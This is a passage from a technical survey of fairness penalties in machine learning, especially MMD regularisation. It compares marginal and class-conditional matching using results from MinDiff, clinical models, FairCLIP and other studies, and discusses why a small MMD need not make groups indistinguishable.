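where the error-rate gap is the larger of the groups' differences in true positive rate and in false positive rate. The bank's classifier from the first section is exactly on this limit: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, its parity gap, and its error-rate gap is zero. If an MMD penalty forced the parity gap to zero while keeping the same separation, the true or false positive rates would have to differ by at least 12 points. Independence can therefore cost equal treatment of people with the same outcome, even where accuracy barely changes.

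### The loss that better training could avoid

Zhao and Gordon also trained encoders on Adult with an adversarial penalty, in which a second network tries to predict sex from z. Their results show that accuracy can drop suddenly as the penalty weight increases.

| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
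| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Increasing the penalty weight from 0 to 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Increasing it further to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and removed almost no more of the gap.

Much of that last loss was avoidable. Matsui Smola and Smola describe a simple way to make any representation fairer, which is to replace z with a fixed value for a random share of people. If a share c of people keep their own z, every difference between the groups' distributions is multiplied by c, and so is the MMD. With the weight-5 model, predicting a low income for a random 12.5% of people would also reduce the gap to 2.8 points. The error would be about 17.6%, because always predicting a low income is wrong for about a quarter of people. Training with a weight of 50 gave an error 2.5 points higher, so random replacement is a useful minimum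 standard for a penalised encoder.

The ideal standard is the best trade-off that any encoder could achieve. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, define it as the lowest possible value of

(1 − w) × (prediction loss of the best classifier on z) + w × (dependence between z and a)

over all encoders, for each w from 0 up to but not including 1. Dividing by 1 − w turns this into the usual penalised loss with λ = w/(1 − w), so w = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and w = 0.99 to λ = 99. They point out that researchers usually minimise such losses by gradient descent, which can settle on an encoder that small changes cannot improve but that is far from the best.

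Sadeghi and colleagues instead derive a formula for an encoder that is close to optimal. To do this, they restrict the encoder to weighted sums of kernel functions centred on the training examples, and replace the prediction loss with a measure of how strongly z depends on y. They also simplify the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion by applying a kernel to the sensitive attribute but not to z. The simplified version detects every kind of dependence if z and the transformed attribute are jointly close to normal. Otherwise it detects only differences in the mean of z, such as a difference between two groups' means. The formula avoids the failures of gradient descent, but its trade-off curve is not the exact limit for an encoder with an RBF penalty.

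On Adult, COMPAS and a newer California census dataset, Matsui Smola and Smola compared their bound with real encoders, including a variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty. Across a range of weights, most classifiers trained on the encoders' representations fell well below the bound. Decision rules with a separate, partly random threshold for each group came much closer.

The decision rules used each person's group and the classifiers did not, so poor encoders cannot explain all of this difference. Matsui Smola and Smola applied the same kind of rules to the MMD encoder's representation at its best setting. On Adult, the rules kept 93% of the separation they achieved with the original inputs, and on the other two datasets they kept nearly all of it. At that setting the encoder had discarded little that was useful for prediction, but it may also have discarded little about the group, which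 this comparison does not measure.

### Google's MinDiff

The clearest evidence that the choice of penalty affects the cost comes from Prost and colleagues at Google, whose bandwidth experiment appeared in the previous section. Their method, MinDiff, is meant for classifiers that make decisions people would rather avoid, such as flagging a comment as abusive. To equalise false positive rates, it penalises only the predictions for people whose true outcome is negative:

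L = (prediction loss) + λ × MMD²(predictions in group 0, predictions in group 1, given y = 0).

MinDiff needs group labels for only part of the training data and none at prediction time. The base-rate bound does not apply, because a perfect classifier has a false positive rate of zero in both groups. MinDiff does not stop the hidden layers from encoding the sensitive attribute, so it protects this classifier's decisions but not a representation that others might use.

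An earlier version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between the prediction and group membership instead of the MMD. Prost and colleagues compared the two penalties on the Adult dataset, using a network of 64 hidden units and batches of 256 people, and averaged 20 training runs at each weight. Without a penalty, the model had an accuracy of 84.5% and a gap in false positive rates of 0.12. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83%, and a Laplace kernel did about as well as a Gaussian one. The correlation penalty never reduced the gap to below 0.02, and at large weights accuracy fell to 65%.

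Prost and colleagues suggest that penalising correlation leaves some of the gap because it matches only the mean and variance of the predictions. With two groups, the correlation is zero whenever the means are equal, even if far more people in one group are above the decision threshold. This explains the remaining gap but not the collapse in accuracy. Predicting that nobody has a high income would give about 75% accuracy and no gap, so a model with 65% accuracy and a gap of 0.02 is both less accurate and less fair. Fairness did not require that loss of accuracy, so it must come from the optimisation or the choice of threshold.

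Prost and colleagues also tested MinDiff in two of Google's production systems and report no noticeable loss of performance in either. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and still 2.82 times with MMD. In a recommender, they measured how often the system ranked an item the user clicked above one the user did not click. The correlation penalty reduced the gap between groups on this measure by 60%, and MMD removed 65% of what was left, leaving about 14% of the original gap.

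### Who bears the cost in clinical models

Average accuracy can hide a loss that falls on one group, or a fairness gain achieved only by making predictions worse for the better-served group. Pfohl and colleagues looked for both problems in 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and sensitive attribute. Their largest set of patients numbered about 8 million, and the outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. They applied MMD penalties to the logarithm of the predicted risk, either across whole groups or only among patients with the same outcome.

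The penalties usually reduced the differences they targeted, but they made predictions worse within nearly every group. When the penalty compared patients with the same outcome, performance fell steadily in all groups as λ rose, with few exceptions. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, usually got worse too. Penalties that compared whole groups had more varied effects and sometimes reduced performance very little.

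In the Stanford hospital data, the AUC for predicting readmission of Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 at λ = 3.6. This may be chance, because the test set contained only about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted. In another case, a measure of unequal predictions for men and women who were later readmitted, which the penalty was meant to reduce, instead rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at λ = 10.

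Some of the lost accuracy was probably avoidable, because Pfohl and colleagues chose the network's size and learning rate for the model without a penalty and kept them for every λ. They also acknowledge that imposing fairness as a constraint might reduce accuracy less than adding a penalty. But the goal itself also reduces accuracy. About 0.6% of the Stanford patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89, so a model that predicts the same distribution of risk for both age groups must be badly wrong about at least one.

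Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. They trained networks on tasks that included recognising X-rays with no sign of disease. For patients with the same true label, they penalised the MMD between each group's scores and everyone's scores. At large λ, the differences between ethnic groups in true and false positive rates fell to about zero. But AUC fell sharply, calibration got worse, and no group's performance improved on any overall measure. Sampling the groups equally during training, with no penalty, did at least as well for the worst-off group as any of the more complex methods they tried.

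Their results also show that model selection can hide the effect of λ. Selecting the setting with the best AUC in the worst-off group favoured small weights, and the gaps in error rates remained. A reader who saw only the selected models might conclude that the penalty does not work, when the selected weights were too small for it to have much effect.

These error rates are only as reliable as the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist who reread 1,200 reports that the software had marked as showing no disease agreed with only 64.1% of the labels, and agreement was lowest for the oldest patients. Equal error rates against such labels do not guarantee equal rates of missed disease, so the penalty may have reduced accuracy for patients in exchange for a fairness gain that was partly an artefact of the labels.

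### When a large weight does nothing

A more recent medical study, *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025), found almost no effect even at very large weights. FairCLIP, published in 2024, is a fairness method for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. It penalises differences between each group's matching scores and those of the whole population, using the Sinkhorn distance, which measures how much one distribution must be moved to match another. The 2025 study repeated the FairCLIP experiments on 10,000 eye scans with clinical notes, and also tried MMD in place of the Sinkhorn distance.

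With a Gaussian kernel and a weight of 200, the distance between Asian patients and the whole population was 0.0031, compared with 0.0028 after ordinary training. For Black patients it was 0.0014, compared with 0.0015. Both differences are within the variation between runs. A Laplacian kernel with a weight of 500 also left the distances essentially unchanged.

The weighted penalty was not too small to matter, since 200 × 0.0028 adds 0.56 to the loss. Bakker and colleagues do not identify the cause, but their set-up suggests several:

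- **Noise.** They computed the distances from samples of 32. For two samples of that size from the same standard bell curve, with σ = 1, the biased estimate of squared MMD averages 0.026, nearly ten times the distance that the penalty was supposed to reduce. The kernel and the scores differ from this example, but a true difference of 0.003 would be hard to detect in such small samples.
- **Small steps.** The learning rates are printed as about 2 × 10⁶ and 4 × 10⁷, which must be misprints for 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. These are roughly 8 and 38 times smaller than the rate for their Sinkhorn version. A larger λ does not make up for this, because they trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size. Once the penalty dominates the gradient, raising λ further barely changes the steps.
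- **Selection.** They chose the weight and learning rate that gave the best AUC on validation data. As in the X-ray study, this favours settings where the penalty interferes least.

English speakers made up 97.3% of the patients, so their scores were bound to resemble those of the whole population, and few patients were left to estimate the distances for anyone else.

In other models, a large weight can fail because the bandwidth is so small that the penalty has almost no gradient for λ to multiply, or because the encoder lowers the penalty just by shrinking z (both covered in the previous section). Before increasing λ again, it makes sense to compare the size of the penalty's gradient with the size of the prediction loss's gradient, and to check whether the MMD falls on a large sample with the scale of z held fixed.

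Even a penalty that reduces its target may not make decisions fairer. With the original FairCLIP code and race as the attribute, the Sinkhorn distance for Black patients fell from about 12,000 to 31, and the AUC for detecting glaucoma fell from 70.1% to 66.3%. The parity gap between racial groups was 11.8 points, compared with 8.8 after ordinary training, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. A likely reason is that the penalty and the diagnosis use different scores. In that code, the penalty equalises a score based on how strongly each scan matches all the clinical notes in its batch, while the diagnosis depends on whether the scan better matches a short text describing glaucoma or one describing its absence.

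## Should groups be matched overall or within each outcome?

Most of the penalties described so far compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. This is marginal matching, and it adds the following term to the loss:

λ × MMD²(Z₀, Z₁).

Class-conditional matching compares the groups separately among people with the same true outcome:

λ × [MMD²(Z₀, Z₁ | y = 0) + MMD²(Z₀, Z₁ | y = 1)].

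Here "| y = 1" restricts both groups to people whose outcome was positive.

With a characteristic kernel, a marginal MMD of zero means that z is independent of a, so every classifier on z satisfies demographic parity. If both class-conditional terms are zero, every classifier on z satisfies equalized odds, because matching the groups among people with y = 1 equalizes true positive rates and matching them among people with y = 0 equalizes false positive rates. MinDiff used only the y = 0 term, so it targeted only false positive rates.

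The equalized odds guarantee covers only the outcome y used in the penalty. Suppose the bank matches groups within each repayment outcome, then gives z to an insurer that predicts car accidents. The insurer's classifier may still have unequal error rates across groups. Matching groups overall would give both companies' classifiers demographic parity.

### Labels and small samples

The marginal penalty requires each person's group during training, but not their outcome. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) notes that independence, unlike criteria based on error rates, does not use the true outcome. A bank can therefore include rejected applicants in the penalty, although it never learned whether they would have repaid. The class-conditional penalty requires both group and outcome for each person, so the bank can include only past borrowers.

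Splitting a batch by both group and outcome also leaves small samples. Suppose two groups are equal in size and have base rates of 0.30 and 0.10. People in the second group with a positive outcome then make up 5% of the data. A batch of 64 contains about three of them on average, and some batches contain too few for the unbiased estimator.

The biased estimator can still be computed with so few people, but its upward bias grows. In the earlier example of identical standard normal groups with σ = 1, it averaged 0.026 for two samples of 32. With ten positives from the first group and three from the second, it averages 0.18, about the same as the true value for groups whose means are one standard deviation apart. Larger batches reduce this bias. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) used batches of 1,024, which would contain about 51 people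 from the 5% subset.

### What a probe can still find

When base rates differ, a probe can still predict the sensitive attribute from a representation with perfect class-conditional matching. Suppose that, in the same two groups of 1,000 people each, z is 1 for everyone with a positive outcome and 0 for everyone else. Both class-conditional terms are then zero. A probe that guesses "first group" when z = 1 and "second group" when z = 0 is right for 300 people in the first group and 900 in the second, an accuracy of 60%.

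This score is not evidence that the penalty failed, because the penalty never tried to remove the difference in base rates. Under perfect class-conditional matching, the groups' distributions of z differ only because they mix the two outcomes in different proportions:

p(z | a = 0) − p(z | a = 1) = (p₀ − p₁) × [p(z | y = 1) − p(z | y = 0)],

where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates. No probe's balanced accuracy can then exceed 50% plus half the base-rate difference, which is 60% here. The same ceiling applies to AUC.

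A probe that exceeds the ceiling on fresh data shows that the matching is imperfect. In the bank example from the first section, the base rates also differ by 20 points, so the probe's balanced accuracy of 67.5% would be higher than perfect class-conditional matching allows. A more direct check is to train one probe on people with a positive outcome and another on the rest. Chance is then 50% for both.

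### Kernel methods for equalized odds

*Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (Chung, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a class-conditional penalty to the logit, the single score that a network converts into a probability. For each outcome, the penalty sums the squared MMD between every pair of groups, using an RBF kernel. This extends the idea behind MinDiff to true positive rates.

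They trained image classifiers on CelebA, the celebrity photographs used earlier for FairSplit, and on another set of face photographs. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy in percent and the equalized odds gap in percentage points.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose, sex | 21.4 | 0.5 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
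| Attractive, sex | 23.7 | 2.5 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| Attractive, age | 20.7 | 11.2 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| Attractive, sex and age | 26.1 | 15.5 | 82.4 | 81.5 |

The best result came from a very uneven dataset. Of the photographs that Chung and colleagues plotted for the first task, 1,298 showed women labelled as having a big nose and 10,949 showed other women. The method worked less well when the groups combined sex and age. Like MinDiff, it protects only one classifier's decisions.

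*Kernel-based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) proposes a criterion for representations that needs only one comparison. It reweights the second group to match the first group's base rate, then computes the MMD between the groups. If the base rates are already equal, this is the ordinary marginal MMD.

Their main theorem shows what happens when base rates differ. For an RBF kernel, it considers a family of smooth classifiers that output probabilities and proves that

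(largest parity gap) ≥ ½ × |(base-rate difference) × D − (their criterion)|,

where D is the MMD between positives and negatives in the second group. If the criterion is zero and z still separates the outcomes, demographic parity must fail. In the example where z is the true outcome, D is 0.887 for σ = 1, so some smooth classifier has a parity gap of at least 8.9 points. A hard cut-off has a gap of 20.

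A criterion of zero does not guarantee equalized odds, however, because opposite differences can cancel. Suppose half of each group repays. In the first group, z is 1 for people who repay and 0 for the rest, and in the second group these values are reversed. Half of each group then has z = 1, so the criterion is zero. But a classifier that approves everyone with z = 1 has a true positive rate of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. The class-conditional penalty would be positive here because it compares the groups separately within each outcome. Ni and Huo prove that estimates of their criterion become reliable as samples grow, but they report no experiments.

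### How matching can create bias

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that removing demographic information is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. They build on four propositions, most of which follow from earlier work:

1. Marginal matching implies demographic parity.
2. When base rates differ, marginal matching limits accuracy, as the bound in the previous section shows.
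3. Class-conditional matching implies equalized odds.
4. If base rates change but the people within each outcome stay the same, class-conditional matching survives and marginal matching does not.

Marginal matching can create bias. A perfect classifier has no gap in error rates between groups. Suppose the base rates are again 0.30 and 0.10, and marginal matching makes the classifier approve 20% of each group. Even with as few errors as possible, its true positive rate falls to 67% in the first group but stays at 100% in the second.

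Predicted risks become biased too. If z has the same distribution in both groups, the average predicted risk must be the same, say 20%. That is 10 points too low for the first group and 10 points too high for the second.

Class-conditional matching also conflicts with calibration within each group. The bank's classifier in the first section satisfies equalized odds, but 80% of the older borrowers it approves repay, compared with 63% of the younger ones.

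Class-conditional matching also causes problems when groups differ within an outcome class. Suppose that among patients with a disease, 80% of men have a severe case but only 40% of women do. Matching requires the same share of sick men and sick women to receive each value of z. If an encoder labels 60% of each group "high severity", it must leave out a quarter of the severely ill men and include some mildly ill women. At best, every man with that label has a severe case, but only two thirds of the women with it do. A doctor who uses the same rule for everyone would undertreat some men. The encoder could also satisfy the penalty by discarding severity, but then nobody could use z to prioritise the sickest patients.

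### What the experiments support

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of matching on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They widened the differences in base rates by removing half the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. They matched the groups using normalizing flows, which are invertible networks with an explicit probability density, instead of MMD. The table shows averages over three runs, with AUC in percent and gaps in percentage points.

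| Dataset or task | Equalized odds gap: none | Marginal | Class-conditional | AUC: none | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 40 | 8 | 89 | 79 | 86 |
| Dutch census | 5 | 31 | 3 | 90 | 71 | 89 |
| Communities and Crime | 20 | 28 | 28 | 85 | 67 | 85 |
| Taiwan credit | 8 | 14 | 1 | 75 | 68 | 75 |
| COMPAS | 15 | 11 | 4 | 71 | 64 | 69 |
| X-ray: fluid in the lungs | 10 | 5 | 2 | 84 | 83 | 83 |
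| X-ray: enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 | 85 | 84 | 84 |

The new bias is clearest in the Dutch data. Marginal matching reduced the parity gap from 30 points to 1, and the AUC of probes for sex fell to 52%, close to chance. But among people with the same outcome, a probe still reached 79%, and the equalized odds gap rose from 5 points to 31. With the original base rates, the gap after marginal matching was still 27 points.

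The effect is less consistent elsewhere. Marginal matching increased the equalized odds gap on four of the seven tasks and reduced it on the other three. The theory rules out a useful classifier that satisfies both criteria when base rates differ, but the equalized odds gap can still shrink if it starts out large. The results also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of the one chosen on validation data, marginal matching increased the gap only on the Dutch data and reduced it on the other four tabular datasets. On three of those four, it made the classifier predict few positives, which can shrink the gap without making the classifier better.

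In the X-ray experiments, moderate marginal matching worked better than strong matching. At about half strength, the equalized odds gaps for the two tasks were 2 points and 1 point, compared with 5 points for both at the strongest setting. The unmatched classifier probably relied too much on sex, so reducing that reliance helped until the matching pushed predictions too far towards parity and began to create the opposite error. Parikh and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods removed demographic information only partially.

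The evidence for class-conditional matching is less reliable than the table suggests. On Adult, the average gap is 8 points in the main results, but the appendix lists gaps of 41, 41 and 48 points for the three runs. The class-conditional figures for the other tabular datasets also differ between the main results and the appendix, while the figures for the other two methods match. On Communities and Crime, the result is based partly on a subset with fewer than 80 records.

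After class-conditional matching, the highest AUC for predicting the group was below the probe ceiling on all five tabular datasets. On the X-rays, probes reached 60% and 62%, above the ceilings of about 55% and 54%, so those representations contained more information about sex than the difference in base rates can explain.

Parikh and colleagues also ran an MMD penalty on both X-ray tasks, but they report MMD results only for fluid in the lungs, from an exploratory experiment with one run per setting. One of five settings passed their test for removing sex, and AUC for the diagnosis fell from 84% to between 80% and 82%. They did not report error-rate gaps for these runs. The propositions apply to any method that achieves exact matching, but the experiments do not show how large the new bias would be with an MMD penalty.

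A class-conditional penalty must compare more than means. In a separate test on the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues equalised only the groups' mean scores within each outcome, and the equalized odds gap stayed between 5 and 8 points, no better than without a penalty. A kernel with a very large bandwidth could fail in the same way, because it also compares little more than means.

### The case for independence

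Class-conditional matching relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, so Parikh and colleagues' conclusion that there is no reason to prefer marginal matching is too strong. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels untrustworthy. *Transparency Tools for Fairness in AI (Luskin)* (2020) points out that college admissions may have no true outcome, only earlier decisions that may have been biased.

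Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups are qualified, but past assessors recognised only a third of the qualified people in the second group. The recorded base rates are then 0.30 and 0.10. A classifier that exactly reproduces these records satisfies equalized odds as measured against them, and the class-conditional penalty is zero, yet it rejects two thirds of the qualified people in the second group. Marginal matching would require equal acceptance rates, as a correct assessment would produce. It would not ensure that the qualified people were the ones accepted, because the encoder still learns from the biased records.

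In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examined two influential sets of arguments against independence and found them rather weak. Following Räz, *Fair Models in Credit* calls independence "non-conservative" because even a classifier that predicts every recorded outcome correctly will usually violate it, so enforcing it changes the status quo. Critics consider this a defect, but people who think the status quo is unjust see it as the reason to use independence.

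Some standards also concern selection rates directly. Under the "80% rule", each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The bank's classifier satisfies equalized odds but fails this rule, because its approval rate for younger borrowers is 76% of the rate for older ones.

The argument against marginal matching is therefore strongest for diagnosis, where a disease may really be more common in one group and a reliable test can confirm it. It is much weaker when the outcomes are arrests or past hiring decisions. It also doesn't help when an encoder's future users will predict outcomes that nobody has recorded yet, because class-conditional matching requires recorded outcomes.

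### Choosing by cause and effect

Veitch and colleagues instead base the choice on how the data were generated. They aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that a person's prediction would have been the same if the sensitive attribute, along with its effects on the inputs, had been different. Nobody can observe this directly, but it implies a condition that researchers can test with ordinary data.

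| How the data arose | Matching implied |
|---|---|
| The outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes signs on an X-ray | Class-conditional |
| The inputs cause the outcome, and a common cause links the attribute to the outcome | Marginal |
| The inputs cause the outcome, and the way people entered the dataset links the attribute to the outcome | Class-conditional |

The last row also assumes that the inputs affected by the attribute add nothing useful for predicting the outcome.

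A counterfactually invariant model uses only the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. In an X-ray, that part is related to sex only through the disease. It is therefore independent of sex among patients with the same diagnosis, but across all patients it differs between the sexes because their disease rates differ. Marginal matching would remove that difference, so it would also remove useful signs of disease.

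Class-conditional matching can be the wrong choice when the inputs cause the outcome. Suppose people repay a loan if they have a high income or wealthy parents, and the bank sees only income. Income has the same distribution in both groups, but wealthy parents are more common in one. Among people who repaid, those without wealthy parents must have a high income, so high incomes are more common among repayers in the group with fewer wealthy parents. The class-conditional penalty would therefore discourage the encoder from using income, while the marginal penalty would not.

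Real lending data may fit none of the three rows. Family background can link group membership to repayment, while the bank's past decisions determine whose repayment it observes. The theorem covers each link separately, but not both at once when the inputs cause the outcome. Even in the cases it covers, zero MMD is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it. Parikh and colleagues add that the counterfactual is hard to define for medical images, because changing a patient's sex could also change their anatomy and how a disease appears. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether choosing a fairness criterion based on causal structure is ethically sound.

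Their experiments used text and non-demographic attributes. They added an RBF penalty to the predictions of BERT, a language model, and tested whether changing irrelevant words changed its predictions. In one test, they added one of two suffixes to common words in clothing reviews and made the choice of suffix correlate with the review's rating. The rating causes the text, so according to the theory, matching should be class-conditional. Swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of predictions with the class-conditional penalty and at best 2.8% with the marginal one. Strong marginal penalties also made the model much less accurate.

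In a second test, the model predicted from a review whether the product was tagged as clothing, and the attribute was whether the review was positive or negative. The product type influences the text, so class-conditional matching was again recommended. Here the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty.

The marginal penalty worked better than the conditional one when Veitch and colleagues predicted whether readers found a review helpful, a task in which the text caused the outcome. They trained on data where positive reviews were less often helpful, then tested on data where they were more often helpful. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below chance on the test set that differed most from the training data. The marginal penalty made the model more robust to this change but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

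## Why can the penalty be near zero while the groups stay distinguishable?

With a characteristic kernel, an MMD of exactly zero means that the groups' representations have the same distribution. But training only brings an estimate of MMD close to zero, and a probe may still identify the groups. Some explanations for this are proven, some come from calculations on simple examples, and some are conjectures about trained encoders.

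### A small MMD does not limit every classifier

Total variation distance (TV) does limit every classifier. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one set:

TV = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

A classifier that uses z approves the people whose z falls in some set S, so its demographic parity gap is at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' distributions of z, and some classifier has exactly that gap. If a classifier is used as a probe to predict group membership, its gap is twice its balanced accuracy minus 1, so the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of (1 + TV)/2.

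For an RBF kernel, MMD is at most √2 × TV. Removing the part that the two distributions share leaves a fraction TV of each group, so μ_P − μ_Q equals TV times the difference between the mean embeddings of the two remainders. The squared length of that difference is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, because kernel values lie between 0 and 1. A large MMD therefore proves leakage. If the true squared MMD is 0.02, for example, some classifier has a parity gap of at least 10 points. *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) makes the same point about kernels in general.

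A small MMD does not prove that the groups are indistinguishable. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, proved that when z can take infinitely many values, every characteristic kernel has pairs of distributions with TV = 1 and an arbitrarily small MMD. Because TV = 1, some probe can distinguish the two distributions in each pair perfectly.

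With the RBF kernel, too, squared MMD can be near zero while TV = 1. Suppose two lists of n points are drawn from the same continuous distribution, and each group's representations are spread evenly over its own list. The lists have no points in common, so TV = 1. But their squared MMD averages (2/n)(1 − E k(X, X′)), which is the bias of the biased estimator and goes to zero as n grows. For a standard normal distribution with kernel bandwidth σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the average is 0.0008.

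A small MMD limits the difference between the groups' averages for smooth functions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give conditions under which MMD goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. Weak convergence closes the parity gap of a fixed classifier as the encoder improves, provided that the limiting distribution has zero probability exactly at the classifier's cut-off. But someone who trains a classifier on the finished representation can choose S to fit whatever difference remains.

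### Groups on alternating points

Suppose z is a single number, and its possible values form a long row of points spaced h apart. The first group occupies the even-numbered points and the second group the odd-numbered ones. Each group has n points, all equally likely. A probe that has learned this pattern identifies a person's group correctly 100% of the time.

In squared MMD, pairs from the same group count positively and pairs from different groups count negatively, so two points j steps apart contribute with the sign (−1)ʲ. If we ignore the ends of the row, all 2n points contribute the same sum. Dividing by n² gives

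MMD² ≈ (2/n) Σⱼ (−1)ʲ exp(−j²h² / (2σ²)),

where j runs over all integers.

| σ | Sum | MMD² for n = 1,000 | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| h/2 | 0.73 | 0.0015 | 100% |
| h | 0.036 | 0.00007 | 100% |
| 2h | 0.00000003 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100% |

The ends of a real row matter only when everything else cancels, so they raise the last value to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ but barely change the other two.

Squared MMD is small here for two reasons. First, the row is long, so each person is similar to only a small share of the others, which gives the factor 1/n. Second, each person has neighbours from both groups, and their contributions nearly cancel when the kernel is wide enough to cover several of them. In the earlier table of two bell curves, the largest possible parity gap was 8 points at a squared MMD of 0.008. At σ = h, the row has about a hundredth of that squared MMD, but its largest possible gap is 100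 points. Converting MMD into a parity gap therefore requires knowing the shape of the distributions.

A probe that separates the groups perfectly could use a function that is 1 on the first group's points and −1 on the second's. The group means of this function differ by 2, so the earlier inequality between means, norms and MMD implies that its norm, which measures its roughness, is at least 2/MMD, or about 235 at σ = h. A linear probe would also miss the pattern, because its single cut-off limits its parity gap to 1/n and its balanced accuracy to 50.05%. A nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the label of the closest known example, would be almost perfect with enough training data.

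This calculation shows that such a row is possible, but it remains a conjecture that ordinary MMD training produces such fine patterns. The encoder would have to change sharply between very similar people, and no theorem shows that gradient descent finds such encoders. Deka and Sutherland still guard against this risk by using a grid of bandwidths, so that the representation cannot hold group information at a scale that a single kernel misses.

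### Would a longer list of tests help?

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the data can take infinitely many values, matching two groups' averages on a finite list of functions cannot guarantee that the groups have the same distribution. One such function could be a fixed classifier's decision.

The proof constructs a second group that differs from the first but satisfies every criterion. Given m criteria, we choose m + 2 separate regions that each contain some members of the first group. The second group is a copy of the first, with the density in each region raised or lowered by some percentage. The total probability must stay at 1, which gives one linear equation for the percentages, and each criterion gives another. These m + 1 equations have m + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution in which some densities change. If the changes are small enough, no density becomes negative.

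The theorem applies to a fixed set of random Fourier features and to an audit that checks a fixed list of classifiers. It does not apply to the exact MMD of a characteristic kernel, which compares infinitely many functions at once, or to representations with few possible values. If z can take only 16 values, comparing the groups' shares at 15 of them is enough to detect any difference between them, because the last share follows from the others.

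Matsui Smola and Smola also calculate that, once the groups match on the m best criteria, the remaining difference is at most 2√λ, where λ is the variance of the data along the (m + 1)th most variable direction in the kernel's feature space. On the COMPAS inputs, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they measure the difference by MMD, which is also almost zero for the row of alternating points.

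### Estimates from small batches

The MMD values so far have been exact values for the whole population, but during training, MMD is estimated from batches. In the earlier example of two identical standard normal groups, with σ = 1 and 50 people from each group in a batch, the biased estimate of squared MMD averaged 0.017, even though the true value is zero. If the true value were 0.017, the groups' means would be 0.3 standard deviations apart, which allows a parity gap of 12 points. A biased estimate of 0.017 is therefore hard to interpret.

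The unbiased estimator is still noisy. When two groups of 50 have the same distribution, its standard deviation is 0.015, so a single batch is too small to reliably distinguish a shift of 0.3 from no difference. With 5,000 people per group, the standard deviation falls to 0.00015. A final check on an encoder should therefore use a large sample, not the per-batch values printed during training.

The bias shrinks as the members of each group move closer together, so it also rewards the encoder for contracting z. In the example, multiplying z by 0.5 lowers the average estimate from 0.017 to 0.007, and multiplying it by 0.1 lowers it to 0.0004, even though the groups were already identical. The rescaling loophole described earlier lowers the true MMD when the groups differ, but here contraction lowers the penalty even when the true MMD is already zero. The unbiased estimator doesn't have this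 problem, because for identical groups it averages zero at every scale.

Noise alone harms training less than it harms monitoring. The unbiased estimator's gradients are correct on average, so training over many batches can reduce differences too small to detect in any single batch.

### From the training data to new people

Averaging the MMD over batches still measures it only on the people in the training data. An encoder chosen to make that MMD small might produce a larger one on new people, just as a classifier can overfit.

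Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, prove a limit on this error that holds for every encoder in a class at once. It therefore also holds for the encoder that training selects. For an RBF kernel and N people split equally between the groups, their bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every encoder in the class satisfies

|estimated MMD² − true MMD²| ≤ 16 √(ln(2/δ) / N) + (73/σ) × G/N.

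The estimate is the unbiased one, and G is the Gaussian complexity of the encoder class, which measures how well the encoders can fit noise. Calculating G involves assigning random normal numbers to each person, finding the encoder whose outputs match them most closely, and averaging the closeness of that match over many assignments. For neural networks with bounded weights, G grows as √N, so both terms shrink as 1/√N.

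The theorem guarantees that a small estimated MMD means a small true MMD, but only with an enormous amount of training data. At 95% confidence, reducing the first term alone to 0.01 takes about 9.4 million people. If one group makes up 5% of the data, the first term is ten times larger, so the same precision takes a hundred times as many people. The second term can be worse, since the bound on G grows exponentially with the number of layers.

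These numbers are for the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller. MMD is also easier to estimate on people who were not used in training, because the encoder does not depend on them and G is therefore zero.

Ni and Huo conclude that a sufficiently small MMD estimate ensures a fair representation. This conclusion is too strong, because their bound is on MMD, not total variation. An encoder that placed the groups on alternating points would satisfy the bound and still let a probe distinguish the groups perfectly.

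### Encoders that lose no information

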